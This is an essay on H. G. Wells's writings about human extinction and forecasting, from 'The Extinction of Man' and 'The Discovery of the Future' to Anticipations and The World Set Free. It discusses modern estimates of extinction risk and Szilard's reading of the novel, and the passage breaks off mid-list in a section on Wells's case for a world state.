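# H. G. Wells on human extinction and the scientific study of the future

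## "The Extinction of Man" (1894): why humanity might die out

Herbert George Wells (1866–1946) was an English novelist, journalist and social critic. Most readers know him for his early scientific romances, such as *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds*, but he also wrote a great deal of non-fiction, much of it about humanity's future. In 1894 he argued in a newspaper essay that human beings could die out as other dominant animals had. In 1902 he told a London audience that scientists could study the future much as geologists study the past. He later forecast atomic bombs, called for a single world government to end war, and proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia. Some historians and philosophers who study threats to human survival now name him as a forerunner.

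Wells came to the subject through biology. Jay's *Man of the Year Million* describes the year Wells spent, from 1884, at the Normal School of Science in South Kensington under the zoologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender. Jay likens Huxley's account of evolution to snakes and ladders, in which the creatures nearest the top had the longest way to slide. Wells later taught science until poor health made him give it up in 1893, then lived by journalism until his fiction began to sell. *The Early Science Journalism of H.G. Wells* (Hughes and Philmus, 1973) lists ninety pieces he wrote up to 1901, most of them unsigned. It also reports his complaint that Huxley was the only one of his teachers who could draw a significant general conclusion from particular facts.

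Later readers bring two modern terms to this material, "existential risk" and "longtermism". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, meaning the death of every human being with no descendants left, or of the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020). Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists care about extinction because it would destroy the value of everything that might have followed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) traces this argument to the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Wells had neither term. In 1894 he asked, as a naturalist, whether anything exempts humans from extinction, and he offered no theory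 of what the living owe to people not yet born.

### The argument from fossils

The *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper, printed "The Extinction of Man" on 25 September 1894. Wells reprinted it with a slight addition in his 1897 book *Certain Personal Matters*, so some writers date it to 1897. Hughes and Philmus confirm the 1894 date by citing the newspaper's date and page.

Wells begins *The Extinction of Man* by saying that people find their own extinction incredible out of "excessive egotism", and he imagines an armoured fish of the Silurian sea thinking the same. Historians of existential risk often quote this opening. He then argues from fossils that the great reptiles of the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs, were as secure as humanity is now, yet they vanished. So did the titanotheres, huge hoofed mammals of North America, and the sabre-toothed cats of the South. When such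 dominant animals died out, most of their close relatives disappeared too, and their successor was usually a rare and unimportant animal from elsewhere on the tree of life. Wells says, in italics, that the rocks never show "a really dominant species succeeded by its own descendants". Some of the South American giants died out without any serious rival, through disease or famine, or perhaps because an unchallenged life had made them inefficient.

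Humanity is a dominant animal too, and there is no scientific reason to treat it differently. Wells therefore concludes that nobody can assume it will keep its hold on the earth over the next few million years.

A few good examples are enough to support that modest conclusion. By the last paragraph, though, Wells makes a much bolder claim, that every other predominant animal reached its complete ascendancy on "the eve of its entire overthrow". This would make supremacy itself a warning sign, and it requires the fossil pattern to hold almost without exception. One of the two claims holds up much better than the other.

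### Four dangers

Wells names four possible causes of human extinction and refers to "a host of others." He gives a different list in his 1902 lecture.

Wells starts at the shore, because human control stops at the low-water mark. Crabs and lobsters mostly live below it, but tropical land crabs already breathe air, and he sees no reason why a future crab couldn't also grow large. Such a crab would be about as hard to deal with as a tiger that could take refuge in the sea. His evidence for size is poor. He cites the fossil *Paradoxides*, which he puts at six feet long, but it was a trilobite, and no trilobite yet found reached half that length.

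Wells gives the octopus a longer treatment, half of it comic. Snails and slugs, which are related to the cephalopods (the group that includes octopus and cuttlefish), have adapted to land, so perhaps a cephalopod could too. In his scenario, a fisherman lands a strange large specimen off Kent, and a Professor Gargoyle classifies it and forgets about it. Then bathers begin to die. The animal has acquired a taste for people from shipwrecks, much as the Colorado beetle switched to the potato, and within a few score years it is coming ashore to hunt holidaymakers. Wells grants that the possibility may be remote, but he argues that people have no means of seriously reducing the numbers of any moderately intelligent sea animal, a claim that twentieth-century whaling disproved.

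The ants of Central Africa are a different kind of threat, because human beings would release a danger that exists in nature. These ants already empty whole villages when they march, and something, presumably ant-eating birds, keeps them from spreading. European settlers might kill off the birds, or "otherwise unwittingly remove the checks".

Wells uses the word "unwittingly" again in the fourth case, a new disease. He says that bacteria, like people, are still adapting, and that for all anyone knows human beings are even now breeding a plague that will kill "the entire hundred" per cent, where earlier ones killed ten, twenty or thirty. He does not say how they might be doing so. In two of the four cases, then, people may cause their own extinction without meaning to, and those two cases hold up best today.

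Three months later, Wells published "The Rate of Change in Species", which offers something like a mechanism for human extinction. According to Hughes and Philmus's summary, he argued that animals which breed early and in great numbers evolve faster than slow breeders, so the small and prolific are the "true heirs of the future". Ants and bacteria fit that description, but humans, with only three or four generations a century, do not.

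As for the plague, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population. Specialists worry more about the deliberate or accidental release of an engineered organism, though they disagree about how much. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones (figures reproduced in Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*). Other researchers call full extinction by such means extremely unlikely.

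### How well the fossil argument holds

Wells is wrong to write that the great reptiles left no descendants. Birds descend from small, feathered, meat-eating dinosaurs, and some ten thousand species of them are alive today. Wells might have known better, since Huxley had argued in the 1860s that birds and dinosaurs were closely related.

Wells's claim can be partly defended, since the giant dinosaurs left no descendants and birds came from a modest side branch. But this defence depends on counting species, while Wells's most impressive example is a whole group, and he cannot switch between the two standards. If the group is what counts, dinosaurs dominated the land for well over a hundred million years, too long to be called the "eve" of their extinction.

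He was also, understandably, wrong about the cause, describing the reptiles as giving way while the mammals emerged from obscurity. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the leading explanation today is an asteroid about ten kilometres across, which struck 66 million years ago. Moynihan notes that explaining the earth's past by sudden catastrophes fell into disrepute among scientists in the 1830s. The idea began to come back only around 1950, and evidence that an asteroid or comet had killed the dinosaurs vindicated it in the 1980s. That long disrepute probably explains why every danger on the 1894 list is a living thing.

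None of this undermines the more modest conclusion that humanity might die out, since more than 99 per cent of all species that have ever existed are extinct. But that figure includes species that were never dominant, so it doesn't support the idea that dominance causes extinction.

### The survival record

Extinct animals can show that humanity might die out, but they are little help in estimating how soon. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, instead address that question using how long *Homo sapiens* has already survived.

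Suppose that natural causes of every kind, known and unknown, give humanity the same chance *p* of ending in any one year. The chance of getting through a single year is then 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 200,000 of them, a cautious figure for the age of the species, is

(1 − *p*)^200,000, or very nearly e^(−200,000*p*).

Put *p* at 1 in 87,000. The exponent is about −2.3 and the chance of surviving this long is about 10 per cent. Humanity would have been lucky, but not absurdly so. At 1 in 14,000 the exponent is about −14.3, and the chance drops below one in a million. Anyone who believes in a natural risk that high has to believe in a quite extraordinary run of luck as well. Older starting dates tighten the limits:

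| Starting point | Yearly risk that leaves a 10% chance of surviving to now | Yearly risk that leaves about one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago (modern humans, Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years ago (Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years ago (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The 10 per cent is the chance of seeing this evidence if the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is above 1 in 87,000. Working out the latter would also require a view of how likely different levels of risk were before looking at the evidence. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 comes to roughly 1 in 870 over a century.

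Typical extinction rates for mammal species also fall below the ceiling, as does the frequency of mass extinctions, which is about one every 30 million years on a generous count.

Wells could have answered, at least in defence of his bolder claim, that humans were scarce for nearly all of those 200,000 years, while he was writing about what happens to an animal at the height of its power. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the bound covers only dangers that have stayed level or declined. If dominance created a new danger, humanity's long history before it became dominant would not reveal it. But it is hard to see what that danger would be, unless people make it themselves. A wide range, a large population and a varied diet all tend to protect other species, and humanity has all three.

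The calculation leaves out dangers that people create, such as nuclear weapons, because the Stone Age survival record has no bearing on them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious upper limit on natural risk. That limit covers Wells's crabs and octopuses but only partly covers his ants and plague, because he has humans changing the odds of both. It still constrains those two risks somewhat. For a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk at least fourteenfold. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a related caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that an old hazard may do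 far more harm to a fragile modern civilisation than it did to scattered bands of hunters.

A different objection is that only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so it will always find an unbroken past, however dangerous its world was. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raised this objection to arguments from the earth's long survival in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) concluded in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record leads people to systematically underestimate such risks.

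Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could raise the ceiling. If a species must take one improbable step before it can read its own fossils, the ceiling rises by less than a factor of two, however improbable that step is. If extinction usually came quickly, the few species to reach science would be those that got there fast, so they would have a much shorter past than humanity does. This evidence loses its force only if reaching science had to take nearly 200,000 years. The three researchers think this implausible, because art and advanced tools appear in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

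Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks they conceded too much. A Martian who had watched the earth throughout, and whose own existence never depended on human survival, would see that the species has lasted 200,000 years and infer that the natural risk is low. A human with the same facts has no reason to infer anything else, since "I am one of the humans" adds no information about the risk. The chance that humanity has lasted this long *and* has produced scientists by now is the original survival chance multiplied by the chance that a species of this age has produced scientists. The second chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels out when one compares rates. Thomas admits that one step, on how to weigh the evidence of one's own existence, will stay controversial. A reader who rejects that step is still left with only the small correction above, unless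 they also accept the compulsory wait.

### The early stories and the cooling sun

Wells had already written about the subject in "On Extinction" (1893), where he called it the "saddest chapter of biological science" and recalled a poem by Thomas Hood in which pestilence leaves two men alive, and then one. Mary Shelley had imagined a plague wiping out humanity decades earlier, in her novel *The Last Man* (1826). About five weeks after "On Extinction", Wells published "The Man of the Year Million", which takes nearly the opposite line from the 1894 essay. In it, humanity's descendants are all head, hands and eyes, and they float in baths of nutrient fluid deep underground until the sun burns out. Within a year, Wells had imagined humanity both replaced and transformed, and he seems not to have felt bound to choose between the two.

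In *The Time Machine* (1895), the leisured classes have dwindled by the year 802,701 into the childlike Eloi, and the workers have become the Morlocks, who live underground and eat them. Bowler (2019), in *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, traces this to the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, who held that a species with too easy a life will degenerate. The traveller then goes about thirty million years further, to a freezing beach under a huge dull sun, where a round creature with trailing tentacles hops about in the shallows. Most critics have taken humanity to be extinct by then, but Eisenstein (1976), in *The Time Machine and the End of Man*, argues that the creature, which is about the size of a human head, is humanity's last descendant.

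The prediction of a cold end was respectable science. Victorian physicists knew of no process that could keep the sun hot for long. Ordinary burning would have used it up in a few thousand years. The best candidate was slow shrinkage under the sun's own weight, which turns gravitational energy into heat. This could sustain the sun's present brightness for only some tens of millions of years, many of which had already passed. Jay credits the physicist Lord Kelvin with the calculation that the sun would go out within a few million years. Kelvin had allowed that an unknown source of energy might change the result, and in the 1920s and 1930s physicists worked out that the sun runs on nuclear fusion, the joining of hydrogen nuclei into helium. The sun has been shining for about 4.6 billion years and has roughly five billion left. It is also slowly getting brighter, so the earth's animals face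 death by heat, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins expect within several billion years. Wells was somewhat bitter about the correction. In a 1931 preface to the novel, which Hauskeller (2013) discusses, he blamed his youthful "naïve pessimism" partly on the "dreadful lies" of scientists who had given life another million years or so.

Wells also used the essay's dangers in his fiction, usually one at a time. Eisenstein connects its man-eating cephalopods with "The Sea Raiders" (1896) and with the tentacled invaders of *The War of the Worlds* (1898). In that novel bacteria do destroy a ruling species, but it is the Martians. "The Star" (1897) adds a threat missing from the 1894 list, a body from outer space that passes close to the earth, drowns and burns much of it, and leaves a remnant of humanity alive. In "The Empire of the Ants" (1905), intelligent, venomous ants drive settlers out of the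 upper Amazon, and the narrator expects them to reach Europe by 1950, or 1960 at the latest.

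## "The Discovery of the Future" (1902): can science foresee what is coming?

In 1894 Wells had asked whether humanity could die out. On 24 January 1902 he gave a lecture on a wider question, whether anyone can know what is coming. He spoke at the Royal Institution, a scientific society in London. Gunn, in *The Man Who Invented Tomorrow*, pictures a short, intense speaker with a voice between a squeak and a falsetto. The journal *Nature* printed the lecture two weeks later, and a New York publisher reissued it as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913).

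### Two types of mind

Wells begins with two ways of judging what people do. One type of mind, which he calls "legal or submissive", looks back to a rule, a right or a precedent. The other, which he calls "legislative" or "creative", looks forward to results. He says that hardly anyone belongs wholly to either type, and that most people switch between them without noticing, which makes their opinions about morals and politics inconsistent.

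Wells gives the example of a solemn promise that would unexpectedly cause someone great suffering if kept. He thinks most modern people would break it and say that they had done evil to avoid a greater evil. If the suffering were smaller and the promise more important, most people would start to waver, but the legal mind would still keep the promise and the creative mind would still break it.

He finds the same split in politics. England fought its medieval wars with France over a legal claim to the French crown. The quarrel over the South African war, which was still going on, was about who had started the fighting and what an old treaty said. He complains that "the future has no rights" against property and past agreements.

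Philosophers now call the creative mind's view consequentialism, the theory that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Wells's version is crude. Someone who judges acts by their results should count the damage that a broken promise does to trust, and should hesitate whenever the results are hard to foresee. Wells partly admits the second difficulty when he says that if people could know nothing about the future, it would be "right and reasonable" to take their values from the past. His case for the creative mind therefore depends on showing that some knowledge of the future is possible.

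### The inductive past and the inductive future

Wells approaches the future by asking how anyone knows the past. People remember a little of it and learn more from witnesses and written records. Until the nineteenth century that was nearly all they had, and for earlier times they relied on legend, such as Bishop Ussher's date of 4004 BC for the creation. Then geologists asked what had caused the "odd-shaped lumps of stone" that had always been lying about, and worked out the history of animals that no human had ever seen. Wells calls this the inductive past. He says he believes in the megatherium, a giant extinct sloth, as confidently as in the hippopotamus that has taken buns from his hand.

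Wells grants that nobody will ever remember the future or read its records, but he suggests there might be an inductive future, known by inference. If scientists studied present causes as thoroughly as geologists had studied fossils, they could throw a "searchlight of inference" forward as well as back. Astronomers already forecast the movements of the heavens, and chemists had forecast elements before finding them. Wells regards successful prediction as the test of any science. He says no first-class mind had yet tried to forecast human society, and he asks what might happen if the laws of social development got as much attention as chemists had given to the laws of chemical combination in the previous fifty years.

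The comparison with geology is weaker than it looks. A few of the many bones a megatherium left are enough to prove that it lived, but there is no such evidence of the future. A forecaster has to reason from causes, as Wells says, and missing one cause can make the whole forecast wrong. Geologists who disagree can also look for more fossils, while forecasters usually have to wait. Astronomers can predict a planet's orbit because very few forces affect it, whereas a great many affect a society.

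### The heap of sand

Wells expects his audience to object that human beings are too unpredictable. He replies that a crowd may be easier to predict than a person, because individual differences average out. In his example, anyone who has seen a cartload of angular sand tipped onto the ground can predict the shape of the heap, but not where any one grain will land.

He then raises a serious objection to his own example. An unusually large grain has no influence on the others, but human thoughts and feelings are contagious, and a person like Napoleon seems able to take over the whole heap. Wells admits that if such people matter as much as they appear to, nobody can hope for more than a "conditional" sort of prophecy about what will follow if people act in a certain way.

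Wells doesn't think great men matter that much. If Julius Caesar, Napoleon, William the Conqueror, the poet Robert Burns and a couple of others had all changed places at birth, he says, history would have run much the same course. He calls great men "the pen-nibs Fate has used for her writing". For listeners who can't accept this, he argues instead that a great man may hurry or delay events, but whatever such a man does against the larger forces will perish, so his lasting effects are still predictable.

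The Spectator (1902), a London weekly, called the lecture striking and singled out the boldness of Wells's view of Napoleon. It also found it curious that his forecast of rising efficiency left out China, which might modernise as Japan had.

### The ends he could not rule out

In the last part of the lecture, Wells considers what the future may contain. He criticises the followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte for expecting society to settle into a final, orderly state. He says nobody who has absorbed Darwin can believe this, because "man is not final". He thinks humanity will probably organise itself as a world state within a couple of hundred years, or perhaps a thousand, and that even this will be only a stage.

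Then he concedes that humanity may never get there. Science cannot rule out, he says, that something will "utterly destroy and end the entire human race and story". He lists the possibilities:

- a great mass of matter from space that scatters the planets and strikes the earth
- a disease that kills everyone, as in the 1894 essay
- poisoned air, from a comet's tail or from vapour inside the earth, as in M. P. Shiel's recent novel *The Purple Cloud*
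- new animals that prey on people by land and sea
- "some drug or a wrecking madness"
- the cooling of the sun, which he thinks the most convincing of all.

The 1902 list reduces the crabs, cephalopods and ants of 1894 to a single item and adds dangers from the sky. It also leaves people responsible for almost none of the dangers. In the earlier essay they might accidentally release the ants or breed the plague, but in 1902 only the drug sounds like something they would make. The list includes no weapon, though Wells wrote about the atomic bomb twelve years later. It also includes no thinking machine, although Samuel Butler had described machines evolving to rival their makers in his novel *Erewhon* thirty years before.

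"And yet one doesn't believe it," Wells continues. He openly offers no evidence against any of these dangers. He rules them out "by an act of faith", because he has come to believe in "the greatness of human destiny" and thinks a moral life makes no sense without some such belief. His closest approach to an argument is that life has climbed from the slime to its present state, which he takes as a promise of further progress. In 1894 he drew the opposite conclusion from the fossils, treating an animal's rise to supremacy as a sign that it would soon fall.

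Wells's candour may be admirable, but the step is harmful. A person who needs hope in order to act can still accept that a plague might kill everyone, and someone who rules that out has no reason to prevent it. Wells proposes no precautions against anything on his list. He moves straight to his closing vision, in which beings "now latent in our thoughts and hidden in our loins" will stand on the earth as on a footstool and "reach out their hands amid the stars". Those beings would be humanity's descendants, so their arrival would not count as human extinction.

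### Averages, accidents and a fixed future

The trouble with the sand heap is that averaging works only under certain conditions. Suppose that *N* people each make some choice, and that individual choices typically differ from the mean by an amount σ. If they all choose independently, the typical error in predicting the average is σ/√*N*. For a million people that is a thousandth of the error for one person. But if people influence each other, so that any two choices have a correlation ρ, the error becomes

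σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If the correlation between individuals is only 0.01, the standard deviation of the crowd's average can never drop below a tenth of σ, the standard deviation for one individual, however large the crowd. Wells saw that opinions spread from person to person, but he addressed this problem only for great men such as Napoleon, and epidemics and financial panics can spread without one.

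In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a sandpile model that provides a counterexample. In the model, one extra grain may move nothing or may start a slide across the entire pile. The general slope is predictable, as Wells said, but the size of the next avalanche is not. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* cites the same kind of effect, in which small disturbances sometimes have large consequences, as a reason forecasters gave up hope of accurate prediction.

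Wells could answer that accidents change only the timing, and that larger forces determine the outcome in the long run. This is plausible for many things, such as the motor car, which somebody would have invented eventually. But it can't be true of extinction, because nobody would be left for those forces to act on. Every item on his list except the cooling sun is, or could be, an accident of this kind, so his method is least reliable on extinction, the most important question.

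He also tells his audience that the events of the year 4000 are "as fixed, settled, and unchangeable" as those of 1600. This seems strange in a lecture that praises people who set out to change the world. Wells says only that knowledge of the future will be general, and so will not affect free will or personal responsibility.

Wells could have given a better answer, which is that a fixed future can still depend on what people do. If a patient is certain to recover because she will take her medicine, she still has to take it. In the same way, human decisions could be among the causes that fix the year 4000. But this doesn't solve the problem that a forecast can also become a cause. Nothing a geologist writes will alter the Jurassic, but a convincing forecast of an epidemic may lead a government to prevent it.

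Wells's view of Napoleon is harder to reconcile with a call to action. If Napoleon made no lasting difference, it is not obvious what the members of the Royal Institution could hope to do. *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902), first published a few months earlier in 1901, suggests an answer. Wells writes there that a world state will come in the end, but that the "bloodshed and avoidable misery" on the way depend largely on people's intelligence and courage. People's choices therefore affect how much suffering comes first and how long the world state takes to arrive, but not whether it does. This is consistent with his view of Napoleon, provided that humanity survives long enough, which Wells could only take on faith.

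He did not hold this position for long. Bell (2017), in *Pragmatic Utopianism and Race*, cites *The Future in America* (1906) for Wells's shifting views on prophecy. By then Wells thought that individuals whom nobody could predict made the greatest decisions, so he had given up most of his reply about Napoleon.

### How the forecasts in *Anticipations* turned out

*Anticipations* is the best test of the theory, since in it Wells had already tried to do what the lecture recommends. He set fiction aside because a story "permits of no open alternatives", and he promised to follow the scientific method. These are five of his forecasts:

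| Subject | What Wells wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motor roads | Special roads with opposing traffic "strictly separated" and bridges at junctions; thousands of miles of them abroad by 1910 | Germany built such a network in the 1930s, and Britain opened its first motorway in 1958 |
| Cities | A Londoner of 2000 may choose a home in "nearly all England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter" | Trains and cars opened much of this area to commuters, though most live far closer in |
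| The aeroplane | A successful flight and safe landing "very probably before 1950" | The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 |
| The submarine | He cannot imagine it doing anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea" | German submarines sank some 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War |
| Germany and Europe | Wars will leave the German Empire "either shattered or weakened"; a federal Europe may be near by about 2000 | The empire fell in 1918; the European Union, which is not quite a federation, issued common banknotes in 2002 |

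The forecast about cities shows his method at its best. Wells admits that he had once extended the trend. London had grown sevenfold in a century, so he had imagined it growing at the same rate, with the people packed into gigantic tenements under roofed streets. Then he asked what limits the size of a city. He assumed that people will spend at most an hour travelling to work and an hour coming home. A town where people walk can therefore reach about four miles from its centre, and one where they ride horses about eight. Cheap trains at thirty miles an hour extend the radius to thirty miles, an area of over 2,800 square miles. Since the area grows with the square of the speed, doubling the speed gives people four times as much land to live on. Wells concluded that faster transport would make cities less dense.

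The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Wells with "uncanny precision" here. The praise is fair for the shape of the modern city but not for its size. Wells thought it "fairly safe" to assume that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would each grow to well over twenty million people. In 2000 Berlin had about 3.4 million and St Petersburg fewer than five million. His figure for London is right only if one counts most of southern England, though that is roughly what he meant by a city of the future. He also expected the telephone to let businessmen work from home.

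Wells was too cautious about flying. He predicted its invention up to half a century too late, and he doubted that it would ever seriously change transport, partly because flying makes people sick and giddy. He did much better on its use in war, writing that once one side controlled the air, the war would be between "a seeing host and one that is blind". In *Daedalus*, his own book of forecasts, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) already treated a 1907 biplane as a relic, and he wrote of Wells that "the very mention of the future suggests him".

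Wells's forecast of land war was partly right. He foresaw a deadlock along a whole frontier, with hidden riflemen in trenches, big guns behind them and entire nations organised to supply them. In the 1890s the Polish banker Ivan Bloch, whom Wells cites, had already forecast a war of entrenchment. But Wells thought a few thousand skilled men might hold a frontier, whereas the armies of 1914 needed millions.

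Wells's worst mistake was about the submarine, and his wording suggests why. He says his *imagination* refuses to see it succeed, then describes the crew's headaches, nausea and near-blindness. He says almost the same about armoured fighting vehicles. His "inductive reason" inclines towards a "land ironclad", but his imagination offers only "iron tortoises gallantly rushed by hidden men". The British army first used tanks in 1916. In both cases he found real defects in an early machine and treated them as permanent, though elsewhere in the book he expects engineers to cure the stench and clumsiness of the motor car very quickly.

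Wells generally did well where a simple physical limit, such as an hour's journey, controlled the result, and badly where he relied on his imagination. His forecasts are far less certain than geology. Most contain a "probably", and many depend on what some nation chooses to do, so they are the conditional kind of prophecy that he was willing to accept in the lecture only as a last resort.

### "Professors of Foresight"

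Wells returned to the subject thirty years later in *Wanted – Professors of Foresight* (Wells, 1932), a talk the BBC broadcast in November 1932 at the end of a programme about communications. A New Zealand newspaper printed long extracts under the title *Is It War?*, which is in the Papers Past archive. Wells said the world had thousands of professors of history but not one person who worked full time on the consequences of new inventions. He wanted "whole Faculties and Departments of Foresight".

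His main example was the motor car. Anyone could have seen at the start of the century that it would get cheaper, fill the roads, take traffic from the railways and spread the population out. A man could now commit a robbery in Devonshire overnight and have breakfast in London. Yet the authorities had left the roads alone until they were congested, and the police were still learning to deal with the "motor bandit". Wells didn't mention that he had predicted much of this in print in 1901. His forecast had made no difference because nobody had the job of acting on it, which is a stronger argument for his professors than any he gave.

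He also warned that people would soon be able to send a parcel of explosives or poison gas through the air to any chosen spot. Germany fired its first flying bombs at London in June 1944.

By 1932 Wells no longer spoke of a fixed future. He was asking for people who would work out what an invention was likely to do, early enough for a government to prepare. Futures studies, the academic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, later tried to provide something similar. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls him a major founding figure of the field and says he first popularised the word "foresight", which governments still use for this work. The historian W. Warren Wagar made a similar connection in the title of an article, *H.G. Wells and the Genesis of Future Studies* (Wagar, 1983).

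Calling Wells a "founding figure" is a little generous if it means that the field grew directly out of his lecture. In the United States, its methods came largely from military planning during and after the Second World War. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an air force project, developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. Wells worked alone and had no such procedure. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction classes *Anticipations* as "genius forecasting", which it describes as valuable when the forecaster is a genius and otherwise "just one person's opinion".

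Some historians doubt that the later methods did much better. In slides for an Oxford lecture, Harrison (2016) judges futures studies "no guide to the future", despite Wells's enthusiasm. Most people in the field would now agree that they can't predict anything of much consequence. They describe several futures that might follow from different choices, which is the conditional prophecy that Wells had hoped to improve on.

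## Atomic bombs, a world state and the World Brain, 1914 to 1945

In 1902 Wells had listed hardly any man-made dangers. Over the next twelve years he came to see war as the main threat. In *The War in the Air* (1908), fleets of airships bomb the great cities, and then credit, food supplies and governments collapse everywhere. Famine and plague follow, and the survivors go back to peasant farming. In 1913 he wrote a novel about a worse weapon, the atomic bomb.

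### *The World Set Free*

The physics came from Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had found with Ernest Rutherford that radioactive elements release energy as they turn into other elements. Wells (1914), in *The World Set Free*, acknowledges that he took long passages from Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium*. Early in the novel, a professor shows an Edinburgh audience a bottle of fourteen ounces of uranium, which he says holds at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. His figure is within a factor of two of the modern one. But uranium takes billions of years to decay into lead, and the professor asks what would happen if someone could speed up the decay.

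A chemist named Holsten manages this in 1933, with a speck of bismuth. He feels like an imbecile who has given a nursery a box of loaded revolvers. He wonders whether a secret association of wise men should look after the discovery, then decides that if he burned his papers, someone else would repeat the work within twenty years. By the mid-1950s atomic engines have made coal and oil worthless and thrown millions out of work, and no government has prepared for it. War breaks out soon after, with France, Britain and a Slav confederacy on one side and the Central European powers on the other.

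The atomic bomb is a black ball two feet across, made of an invented element called Carolinum. The bomb-thrower bites off a small stud to let in air, then drops the ball over the side of the aeroplane by hand. The air activates a coating, which makes the outer layer of Carolinum radioactive, and that layer releases more of the activating substance, so the reaction spreads inwards. Carolinum gives out half its energy in 17 days, half of what remains in the next 17, and so on. After *t* days the fraction left is

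2^(−*t*/17).

Such a bomb could release at most about one two-millionth of its energy in its first second, so it melts into the ground and burns there like a small volcano.

Real atomic bombs depend on fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If the number of splittings doubles at each step, after 80 steps it reaches 2^80, or about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

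| | Wells's bomb | The Hiroshima bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Source of energy | Radioactive decay, started artificially | Fission of uranium |
| Time to release half the energy | 17 days | Less than a millionth of a second |
| Delivery | One man lifts it over the side | A heavy bomber carried it; it weighed over four tonnes |
| Effect on the city | A burning crater and abandoned land for decades | Immediate blast and fire, then radiation sickness; people rebuilt the city within years |

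Some of Wells's details don't work even if his premises are accepted. A two-foot ball as dense as uranium would weigh more than two tonnes. With a 17-day half-life, a bomb would lose all but a three-millionth of its power in a year, yet the narrator, looking back from some time after 1975, says the craters are still exploding. The abandoned circles of land, about twenty miles across, resemble the zone around the Chernobyl reactor more than they resemble Hiroshima.

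More than two hundred cities and bases burn, including Paris, Berlin, Moscow, Chicago and half of London. Wells's 1921 preface dates the war to 1956, but in the story the fighting is still under way in the spring of 1959. That June a French ambassador, Leblanc, gathers 93 rulers, ministers, journalists and scientists at Brissago in Switzerland. They give up their separate powers, proclaim a world state, and begin seizing all the Carolinum. The king of the Balkans hides some bombs and sends an aeroplane to destroy the new council, but the council's guards shoot the crew.

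### What Leo Szilard took from the novel

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in Berlin in 1932. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that it made a great impression on him, but that he regarded it only as fiction. In September 1933, by then a refugee in London, he read that Rutherford had dismissed large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". He recalled that it occurred to him while crossing Southampton Row that an element could sustain a chain reaction if it gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed. Restricted Data, a blog on nuclear history, mentions disputes about the details of this story.

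Szilard didn't yet know of a suitable element. He wrongly suspected beryllium because physicists had published an incorrect mass for helium. He still filed patents on the idea from March 1934, and he assigned the crucial one to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. It remained unpublished until 1949. He said he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". Patents normally make inventions public, but a historian interviewed in 2014 by MIRI, a Californian research institute, explained that physicists of Szilard's generation had begun to use them to assert control over their work.

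By Szilard's account, the novel influenced what he did with the idea once he had it, but gave him neither the physics nor the belief that it was possible. He was speaking more than twenty-five years later, but some evidence from the time supports him. In March 1934 he sent pages of the novel to the industrialist Hugo Hirst, remarking that the writers might prove better forecasters than the scientists.

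The novel predicts the consequences well but gets the mechanism wrong. Its often admired date of 1933 for the discovery of artificial radioactivity is a coincidence, and slightly off. Szilard says the discovery happened that year, but Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie announced it in January 1934. Wells also expected atomic engines to come before atomic bombs, whereas the bombs came first.

Holsten was right about secrecy. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered uranium fission without using Szilard's secret patent. Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he drafted Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt of the danger.

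### The case for a world state

Wells had expected a world state since *Anticipations*, mainly because faster transport was making countries too small. Atomic weapons gave him a more urgent reason. In his 1921 preface, Wells says that carrying on with separate sovereign states will bring disaster after disaster and may "destroy our race altogether". His argument, drawn from the preface and the story, goes roughly like this:

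1. Science keeps adding to the energy people can command, and therefore to their power to destroy, but does nothing for their ability to escape.
2. Destruction also becomes easier, until one man can carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city.
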